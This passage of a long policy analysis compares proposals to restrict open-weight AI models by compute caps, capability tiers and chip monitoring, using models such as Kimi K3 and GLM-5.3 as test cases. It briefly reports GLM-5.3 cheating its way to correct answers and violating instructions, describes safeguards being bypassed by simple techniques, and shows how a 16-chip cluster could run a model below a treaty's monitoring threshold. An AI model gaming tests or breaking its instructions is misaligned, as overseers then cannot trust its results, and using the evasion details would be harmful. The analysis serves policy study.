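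Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do when they have done no harm. The sponsors have a stronger case on this point. Governments restrict explosives and pathogens before anyone gets hurt, and if superintelligence might kill everyone, waiting for the harm makes no sense. Some people in the industry agree that the danger is that great. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, as saying that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These are good reasons to ban superintelligence early, but they don't justify a list of traits so broad that it covers a model for helping programmers.

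Aguirre's tiers address the same worry more flexibly, because a developer whose model has a dangerous ability can still try to prove that the risk is acceptable. The ban on precursor traits, as Reason quotes it, does not allow this. Marcus makes a similar point about the whole proposal and recommends newer wording by Aguirre that would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. For anything stronger, an independent authority would have to agree that the developer had shown, with high assurance, that it could align and control the system.

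That wording is less restrictive for open models than *Keep the Future Human*, which measures systems against human experts. If "current frontier" moves forward as AI improves, developers could keep building open models behind it, but if it means the frontier of September 2026, they would eventually reach a fixed limit. Under either reading, the sentence covers only development, not who may have the weights.

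### Acting alone, and the bill's prospects

Marcus supports a new AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but not a permanent ban by one country alone. He thinks such a ban would guarantee that the United States falls behind. The bill instructs the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, and Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, but the American ban would not depend on any agreement. Until China agreed to limits, its companies could keep publishing models that Americans were forbidden to download but everyone else, including criminals abroad, could still get.

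Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, raised the same objection to a mandatory pause. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply addresses people who oppose any binding rules, but not those who would accept binding rules if China did too.

Other opponents object to the loss of benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical progress and cheaper goods. He made the statement before the bill's text came out, and he treated the proposal as a ban on progress in general. That overstates the pause but is close to what the bill's list of traits would do. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' fears, credited them with taking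 superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and is very unlikely to do so soon. Fortune considers passage unlikely in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

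Casar has since turned to a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that the bill would be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the larger act. Reason notes that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

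The skinny bill's effect on open weights would depend on which parts of the act he borrows. A ban on using AI to build its successor would mainly restrict the large laboratories, and developers could still publish models made in other ways. If the bill instead copied the ban on possessing any system with the capacity to automate AI research, it would forbid Americans to keep a copy of the best open models for programming, whatever they used them for.

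## Which models each plan would allow to be published

All three main plans would let developers publish a protein-structure model and probably a small language model. None would likely let them publish a model like Kimi K3. The plans differ on models in between, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

The comparison assumes that each plan is in force and that a developer wants to train each model from scratch, so it does not cover copies already in circulation.

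### How much computation the models took

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many open models and scores them on its index of general capability. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on that index, and OpenAI's o3 scores 147.

| Open-weight model | Training FLOP | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 105 |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
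| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |

DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6 and the largest open Qwen3 model each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is typical of the good open models of 2025.

Kimi K3 needs a rougher estimate, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. Its predecessors give some idea. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, and Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that K2.5 added about 15 trillion more. If Moonshot trained K3's 104 billion active parameters on somewhere between K2's number and the combined total, the standard formula gives

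$$6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11} \times 1.55 \times 10^{13} \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11} \times 3.05 \times 10^{13} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

plus whatever the reinforcement learning took. So K3 is probably at 1 to 2 × 10^25. That could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which matters for ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 but not for MIRI's cap of 10^24.

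### The results

A dagger (†) marks each inferred cell, either because the plan doesn't address the point or because the answer depends on an estimate or a judgement that officials would have to make. "ControlAI" refers to *A Narrow Path* with the 2025 licences, "Aguirre" to *Keep the Future Human*, and "MIRI" to the November 2025 agreement.

| Model | Plan | May a developer train it? | May the developer publish it? | Clause that decides |
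|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | ControlAI | Yes† | Yes† | Ban on unbounded AIs, which a simple safety case satisfies† |
| | Aguirre | Yes | Yes, perhaps after a safety case† | Tier RT-1 |
| | MIRI | Yes, with approval above 10^22 FLOP and an exemption above 10^24 | Yes† | Article IV |
| Small language model, 10^23 FLOP | ControlAI | Yes† | Probably† | Ban on unbounded AIs† |
| | Aguirre | Yes† | Yes, perhaps after a safety case† | Tier RT-1† |
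| | MIRI | Yes, if American and Chinese inspectors approve | Yes† | Article IV, monitored range |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | ControlAI | Probably† | Doubtful† | Ban on unbounded AIs† |
| | Aguirre | Yes, after registration† | Only with a safety case that allows for retraining† | Tier RT-2† |
| | MIRI | No | No† | Article IV, cap of 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | ControlAI | Probably† | Doubtful† | Bans on unbounded AIs and on AIs improving AIs† |
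| | Aguirre | Yes, after registration† | Only with a safety case that allows for retraining† | Tier RT-2† |
| | MIRI | No | No† | Article IV, cap of 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, about 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI | Only with a training licence† | Almost certainly not† | Application licence† |
| | Aguirre | Only with an approved safety plan† | No† | Tier RT-3, killswitch† |
| | MIRI | No† | No† | Article IV, cap of 10^24† |

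Of the three plans, MIRI's agreement has the strictest limits on training but the loosest on publication. As written, it lets developers publish any model they are allowed to train. The other two plans make publishing a model harder than training it, and the difference grows as models become more capable.

MIRI's cap would forbid anyone from training gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1 again, since both used four to five times as much compute as it allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They argue that the cap needs a safety margin, not that all those models were dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1 in stages wouldn't get around the rule. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, and the extra training comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times MIRI's limit on post-training.

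The cap would also stop some modest models. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop, but Meta trained it on so much text that its training compute slightly exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4 is slightly under the cap and scores 16 points higher. Scores for small models are uncertain, but the ranges Epoch gives for these two barely overlap. MIRI's plan would therefore forbid training Llama 3.1 8B but allow Phi-4, even though Phi-4 is the better model.

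ControlAI's threshold is higher but has the same problem. It would not cover gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1, but it would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly ten times as much compute as R1 and scores 14 points lower. Unless the regulator chose a general intelligence benchmark that R1 or gpt-oss-120b passed, only the four prohibitions would apply to them. Neither model surpasses people in general tasks, and whether either model breaks out of its environment depends mostly on who is running it. That leaves the ban on unbounded AIs, which requires a safety case that covers retrained versions.

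The ban on AIs improving AIs is a further problem for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released R1 with smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs, so on a strict reading the release included the result of a forbidden activity. DeepSeek could have left out the smaller models, but anyone who downloaded R1 could then have made them. The ban also affects Kimi K3 in two ways. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models and distilled them into K3. K3 then rewrote a core component of DeepSeek's models and cut that component's running time by 55%.

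Under Aguirre's tiers, the small language model has strong generality and nothing else, even allowing for progress since 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year, 10^23 FLOP in 2026 does the work of

$$10^{23} \times 3^{3} = 2.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in 2023, about an eighth of what GPT-4 took. Aguirre doesn't count GPT-4 as expert-level, so a small model is probably safely in RT-1 for now.

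DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are harder to place. Aguirre counts o3 as expert-level, and on Epoch's index the two open models are between two thirds and three quarters of the way from GPT-4 to o3. An assessor could defend placing them in RT-2 or not, but RT-2 seems more likely. If the assessor decided that someone could easily turn them into agents, the models would move up to RT-3 and fail because they lack a killswitch.

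Kimi K3 probably belongs in RT-3 already. Moonshot AI says K3 designed, optimised and verified a small chip in a single 48-hour autonomous run. Companies choose their best demonstrations, so this doesn't show that K3 is reliable over two days. But Aguirre's definition only requires that a system can carry out long tasks without much supervision.

Under the liability rules, Moonshot might escape strict liability for K3 even though the tiers would forbid it to publish the model. If regulators set the compute safe harbour at the highest level allowed, 10^26 FLOP for training, K3 would be well below it. But to claim the safe harbour, a developer must also estimate the model's maximum inference speed, and Moonshot could only guess at this for copies on other people's hardware.

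### Why the plans draw different lines

The plans differ partly because they are meant to prevent different things. MIRI's researchers mainly fear superintelligence, which could cause a catastrophe whether or not its developer published it, so they would stop the training. Under Article II of their agreement, officials must assume that any unauthorised training run over the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. Aguirre worries most about autonomous general agents. He would accept a very large model without autonomy under certain conditions, but might reject a smaller one that has it. ControlAI also wants to prevent superintelligence, but its application licence is designed to control what people do with finished models.

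The risk of misuse is the most specific objection to open weights, which is why Aguirre's plan requires assessors to assume that people will remove guardrails. MIRI's text has no equivalent rule and doesn't instruct inspectors to consider what strangers might do with the weights, so its treatment of small open models would seem rather lax to someone worried only about misuse.

The choice between compute and capability also depends on who enforces the rule. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments that don't trust each other benefit from a numerical limit because it prevents arguments over what a vaguer phrase means. That probably justifies some odd results like the one with Phi-4 and Llama. The use of a number is also why few of MIRI's answers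 on training have daggers. National regulators can more easily use a phrase such as "expert-level" because a domestic court can settle what it means, but developers have to guess until a court does.

The proposals also differ in how much they rely on evaluations. MIRI would use tests of finished models mainly to adjust the limits. If a test revealed an urgent danger, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the cap for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower after that. ControlAI relies on tests more, since its regulator would compare systems with human workers and judge safety cases. Aguirre relies on them most, and would allow an RT-2 model to be released if its safety case holds up and auditors have tried to break the model, both as ordinary users and with access to its internal workings.

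Results for Kimi K3 show how difficult it is to rely on tests of an open model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI and cyber security, reports that K3 completed a long attack scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed it six or seven times. Suppose K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent. The chance that an auditor who ran the test three times would see only failures is

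$$0.9^{3} \approx 0.73$$

The auditor would therefore probably conclude that K3 couldn't do it. But someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A low success rate is much more reassuring for a hosted model, because its owner can notice the failed attempts.

K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best earlier open model scored 24%. According to the paper, K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark and is very uncertain. That uncertainty makes K3 harder to release under Aguirre's plan, which requires the developer to show that the risk is low, but would make it easier to release under a rule that allowed release unless a regulator proved danger.

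### Can anyone check that a model is narrow?

A protein-structure model is easy to check. It takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs the positions of atoms, so no one can ask it for malware. An inspector can see this from the program and the training data without running any tests. A language model that answers only medical questions is harder to check, because users can type any request and the files don't show the limits of what it can do.

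In its submission to the White House, ControlAI describes "tool" or "narrow" AI as lacking the kinds of capabilities that make AI dangerous to develop, but it doesn't define "narrow". Officials would need to know a model was safe before they could call it narrow, so the word can't help them decide which models are safe. In practice the decision depends entirely on the safety case, and it is much easier to find a dangerous ability through testing than to prove that a model lacks it.

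The clearest definition is in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, which describe a narrow system as having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks "that it is specifically designed and trained for". Auditors can compare that scope with the training records. They could also test for strong generality by retraining a model on an unrelated task with a small, fixed amount of compute, though Aguirre doesn't suggest how much.

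One of Aguirre's own examples shows how easy the definition is to misapply. He lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and video games, as strong in generality. But DeepMind used a general training method to train a separate network for each game, so the chess network can only play chess. If a regulator followed the example, somebody who published only that network might need an RT-2 safety case for it.

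MIRI's agreement avoids most of the problem because it puts the same limits on narrow and general models. Narrowness matters when a developer wants an exemption, and for that the agreement relies on a list of examples and the judgement of the technical body's head instead of a definition. But its inspectors would be best placed to check a claim that a model is narrow, because they would see all the training code and data beforehand and could ask for the finished model.

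Suppose a company takes gpt-oss-120b and trains it further on hospital records. The resulting model may write excellent medical notes, but it can still write code, and someone could restore most of the abilities it lost with little further training. Under ControlAI's rules, the company would need no application licence, because gpt-oss-120b is below the training threshold, but the safety case would have to cover the leftover abilities. Aguirre would count the model as general. MIRI's limit on post-training makes no allowance for training meant to specialise a model. The exemption clause mentions the other two thresholds but not this one, so the company might not be able to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to specialise an old model, though it could get an exemption to train a new medical model with ten times as much compute.

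The company could instead use a general model to make one that really is narrow. It might have Kimi K3 label a million hospital records, then train a small program that sorts new records into twenty categories and can do nothing else. MIRI's rules would count only the small program's own training. Aguirre's rules would also count K3's training, but the company could still claim the safe harbour for narrow systems. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs might forbid this process, although the resulting program would be among the least dangerous kinds of AI. An exception for products with a fixed set of outputs would allow it without weakening the ban much.

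A company might also leave the model general and restrict its use, such as by putting K3 behind a web form that accepts only insurance claims. This works while the company hosts the model, and ControlAI's application licence would let a regulator check the declared purpose. Once the weights are public, people can use K3 without the form. MIRI would forbid training the model unless the company had an exemption.

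Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it remains very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification", but the definition of a narrow system has no such condition. A developer could therefore train a general model to refuse everything except insurance questions and argue that it was now narrow. Assessors would probably reject this, but putting the same condition in both definitions would be safer. A stricter rule could accept a model as narrow only if its inputs and outputs rule out other tasks. Inspectors could apply that rule quite reliably, and most models for predicting protein structures or sorting medical images would pass. However, every chatbot would count as general, including ones far too weak to be dangerous.

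## What the plans can do about models already released

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November, and TechNode noted that people could now run the model independently. Deleting the Hugging Face page would not affect copies already downloaded. If 10,000 people each had a copy and governments destroyed 99.9% of the copies, ten would remain, and any one of their owners could put the model back online the same day.

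None of the main plans proposes recalling released models. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre acknowledges that a capability is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" once it has spread, and treats this as a reason not to build dangerous systems. That advice doesn't address K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which would already be in circulation when any of these plans took effect.

Governments have far more control over hosted models than over released ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should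 Be Done* (2026) attributes the decision to security fears and calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. The shutdown was reversible, and by September a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was publicly available.

The same order aimed at Kimi K3 could have stopped American firms from hosting it, but people with the weights would have kept using it. Supporters of open weights could fairly cite the June order in their favor. Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, and only a downloaded copy can't be taken away like that.

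### What governments could still control

Governments can't retrieve copies of models already released, but they could regulate the websites that offer them, the companies that run them for customers, the chips they run on, and any further training. They could also ban possession. The table shows what each plan provides.

| | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | not mentioned | possibly liable for the most dangerous models | not mentioned |
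| Companies that run the model for others | safety case required; cloud providers check customers' identities | liable for the most dangerous models; speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s | allowed, with inspections of large clusters |
| Chips | licence above about 100 H100-equivalents | regular permission from about 1,000 H100-equivalents | inspections above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Further training | licence for applications of modified models | counts towards the 10^27 FLOP cap, along with the original training | approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^23 |
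| Private possession | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Only the Sanders-Casar act makes it an offence to possess a dangerous model. It also imposes duties to remove dangerous capabilities and destroy any superintelligence.

ControlAI's application licence is for developers who build on "a licensed model", but nobody licensed Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained it in China before any such system existed. Under a literal reading, a company that fine-tunes K3 isn't modifying a licensed model and doesn't need the licence. ControlAI almost certainly didn't mean to exempt the strongest open models. A regulator could demand a licence for K3 after the fact, but Moonshot would have little reason to apply, and a start-up building on K3 can't write a risk plan for a training run that another company finished years ago.

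The ban on unbounded AIs does more, because it covers deployment as well as development. A cloud company that offered K3 without a safety case would break the ban, and the regulator could then delete the company's systems. That wouldn't help the regulator find the other copies, though.

Aguirre's liability rules also cover those who provide a model, which arguably includes a website that offers the weights for download. Hugging Face might therefore be liable for a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. But a company that hosts K3 could probably claim the compute safe harbour if regulators set it at the highest permitted level. It could claim this more easily than Moonshot, because it can measure the model's maximum speed on its own servers.

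Aguirre's cap on inference would hardly restrict the use of a model like K3, and it would not affect a criminal running one copy. The model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, or 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP. At 100 tokens a second, one copy runs at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so nearly five million copies would have to work together as one system to reach the cap.

MIRI's proposed agreement would deliberately allow existing models to stay in use. Scher and colleagues see continued use of AI chips as an incentive for countries to join, and they give the current versions of ChatGPT as an example of a service that could continue. If inspectors couldn't tell whether chips were training a model or running one, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would not normally ask what a running model is being used for.

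Rules on further training are easier to write than to enforce. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring people who modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, and requiring the original developer to add safeguards and limit certain modifications. Once the weights are public, the original developer can no longer limit modifications, so governments have to rely on the people who modify the model, and must find them before enforcing any duties.

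### What it takes to run Kimi K3

MIRI's plan has the lowest monitoring threshold. It would monitor groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which secret training becomes impractically slow. Kimi K3's weights, at roughly 1.5 terabytes, just fit on nineteen H100s, which is over that threshold.

But the limit is based on how fast chips calculate, not on how much memory they have. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes.

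| Chip | Memory | Chips needed to hold K3 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 19 | 19 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 11 | 11 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 16 | about 2.4 |

A working system needs a few more chips, because long conversations also take up memory. Two ordinary servers with eight H200s each would hold K3 with about 750 gigabytes to spare. Together they count as exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Monitoring starts above 16, so their owner could legally run K3 with no inspector present.

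Even at a tenth of its full speed, this cluster could write

$$\frac{0.1 \times 16 \times 10^{15}}{2.1 \times 10^{11}} \approx 7{,}600\ \text{tokens per second}$$

spread over many tasks at once. That is more than 600 million tokens a day, enough for a serious hacking operation.

Someone who needs much less output may not need AI chips at all. An ordinary server with two terabytes of memory can hold the model. It must read about 52 gigabytes of active parameters for each token, so with a memory speed of 500 gigabytes per second it could write at most ten tokens a second. That is very slow for hacking but fast enough for writing a long set of instructions.

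Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would rule out the H200 servers but not the H20s. Governments could limit memory instead, but many companies run databases on servers with a terabyte or more, so inspectors would have to visit many businesses that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's limit is a poor way to restrict the use of finished models, though it is sensible for training.

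### How well safeguards have lasted

If safeguards stayed in place after release, it would matter less who had copies of a model. So far they have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models in the study. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells a competing product, so the comparison deserves some caution.

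Leaving dangerous material out of training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models, then trained the models on such text to see whether the knowledge came back. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this further training, but they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

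By the standard formula, the most demanding of those attacks took about

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Filtering is the most promising safeguard of this kind, but its success was against a small budget. MIRI's agreement would let anyone use about 800 times that budget without approval, so the result doesn't show that filtering would withstand a determined attacker with 16 chips.

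Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro less thoroughly, and the filtering reduced the model's hacking skill only modestly. The company removed cybersecurity data from reinforcement learning and the stage before it, but not from K3's original training. In any case, a developer can filter only models it has yet to release. If Moonshot published a safer K3 tomorrow, anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

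### Whether it is safe to leave these models in use

Scher and colleagues would extend controls to inference once a model could cause catastrophic harm, or substantially automate AI development, through inference alone. They don't specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, although they mention wide-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI.

In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, far behind the 76.2% average of the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That result is already out of date, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits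 from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and had restricted it to trusted defenders to give them a head start.

Outside tests support this picture. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate evaluation, the model violated its instructions. The Firefox experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is more worrying because the victim only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files and steal passwords. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the $1,000 of computing behind the attack would pay for 16 H100s for about 21 hours, so MIRI's chip limit would not have prevented it.

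Open models can therefore already enable serious crime through inference alone. The tests don't show that these models can cause a catastrophe. An attack on Firefox stops working once users install the update, and breaking into a browser falls far short of shutting down a country's electricity supply. But Barry estimates that open models are only six to seven months behind closed ones, so if developers keep publishing weights, open models may soon be able to cause a catastrophe.

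The risk from biology is harder to judge. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's o3. This was a good test of that model, but it offers little reassurance about K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which are much stronger. Astral Codex Ten argues for calm on more general grounds, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. It says AI would presumably make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments a warning. But the post admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points.

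The condition about automating AI development may be closer to being met. In one of Moonshot AI's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a human body and trained a controller to make it walk. It ran experiments, worked out why some had failed and changed its approach. The simulated body collapsed within seconds at first, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot chose this example, so it may not be typical, and training a walking controller is different from improving a language model. But it is still machine-learning research, and a copy of the model on two H200 servers could do it continuously.

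Controls on inference now look necessary. They are feasible for hosting companies, many of which already watch for customers trying to make biological weapons. To control private copies, inspectors would need access to much smaller groups of chips and would have to learn what the owners were asking the models.

Astral Codex Ten argues that campaigners should wait, because pushing for a ban now would waste their political capital when governments will ban open weights anyway after the first serious attack. That may be good political advice, but a ban passed after the attack would leave the model that caused the damage in circulation. This might be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws, and each flaw they fix stays fixed. Waiting is much riskier for biology, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

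### Old models can improve

All these tests measure what a model can do with present methods. A model may also have latent capabilities, abilities that its training made possible but nobody yet knows how to bring out. If someone later finds a way, every existing copy becomes more capable, including copies that regulators once judged harmless.

The clearest demonstration is *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that did not reason at length before answering. They selected 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. Training the Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

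On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 8 and the retrained one solved 15. When the researchers also kept the retrained model reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, it solved 17. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, averaged about 13. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the chosen thousand raised the score only from 15 to 16, which suggests that the original model already had most of the ability. The test is small, and results in mathematics may not carry over to hacking or biology, but the gain is too large to put down to luck.

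Sixteen H100s is exactly the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored. At half speed, the whole training run came to

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 26 \times 60 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about an eight-hundredth of the amount that needs approval. The last two problems took no training at all, so no limit on training could have prevented that part of the improvement.

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides newer evidence. Moonshot reports gains over K3 in every domain, including a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on its own test of long coding tasks. The score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled. This is weaker evidence than s1 that models can be improved with little computing power, because Moonshot used a great deal of it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, notes that Moonshot changed the data in a stage before reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro may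 not have started from exactly the K3 that people downloaded. MIRI's limit on post-training might well prevent an upgrade like this one but still allow one like s1.

Astral Codex Ten offers the reassurance that people with an open model can use it but not improve on it. The s1 result makes this doubtful, because Muennighoff and colleagues did improve an open model, although they relied on a stronger model for their training examples. Frontier models that predate a treaty could still supply such examples for as long as anyone ran them.

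Among the measures in the three plans, only MIRI's research restrictions would address the cause, because they would stop people from looking for better methods. But the agreement's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Notes elsewhere in the agreement say the research ban should cover inference algorithms, so officials would have to decide whether making a model think for longer counts as prompting or as an inference algorithm.

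Aguirre's proposal doesn't restrict research, but it would count the Gemini model's training compute towards the s1 model's total. A company that published or hosted the resulting model could therefore lose its safe harbour. This wouldn't affect somebody who repeated the experiment at home and kept the model.

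## Whether safety testing could replace a closed general tier

Governments could test every strong general-purpose model and let its developer publish the weights if the model passes, instead of capping training. This would avoid some of the odd results of a FLOP limit. For example, MIRI's cap would stop anyone from training Llama 3.1 8B, a model that would immediately pass any sensible test. Testing would also let developers keep publishing better models for as long as the evidence supported it.

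### Release by tiers and stages

Özcan and colleagues would have AI safety institutes set the risk thresholds and document the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights.

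The scheme needs common standards because developers now decide for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile let anyone download an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but the example shows that one company's caution achieves little. Özcan and colleagues also concede that AI may eventually become too capable for any tier that is safe to open. Their scheme would then keep the best models closed, as Aguirre's would.

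Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American AI company would widen access to a model in stages.

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | vetted defenders, later the public under monitoring | fix weaknesses early and see how people misuse the model | yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | vetted defenders | build tools that detect and block attacks | yes |
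| Direct study of the weights | vetted safety researchers | learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become | only if the weights stay on controlled machines |
| Published weights | everyone | let people own, inspect and change the model | no |

A model need not reach the last stage. The company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and might publish a model later if defences had improved. It hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step.

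Thinking Machines has published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before the release, it ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations to look for dangerous behaviour, and retrained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. The retrained copies were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than open models already available, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small was unlikely to add much risk.

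That seems reasonable for models well behind the frontier, but it would make a poor general rule. Retraining a model to comply mostly reveals what it can already do, and says little about what someone could teach it. OpenAI's harsher test of gpt-oss-120b at least tried to measure that. Comparing each model with those already online also lets the risk creep up. Suppose fifteen releases in a row are each 5% more dangerous than the one before, a difference that testers might well call immaterial. The last is then

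$$1.05^{15} \approx 2.1$$

times as dangerous as the model that was online at the start. The least careful developer also sets the standard for everyone else. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, any weaker hacking model looked harmless by comparison.

### Taking the dangerous parts out

Testing would be much more useful if developers could remove dangerous abilities without reducing general intelligence. Thinking Machines suspects this is possible in biology, where a lot of dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and results that a model learns from particular documents. A model not trained on those documents might be unable to work out their contents.

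*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a cheaper alternative to training separate filtered models. For each dangerous subject, the method adds a small block of neurons to every layer of a model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology blocks always learn from it, while the general weights learn from it less often. Deleting the virology blocks afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

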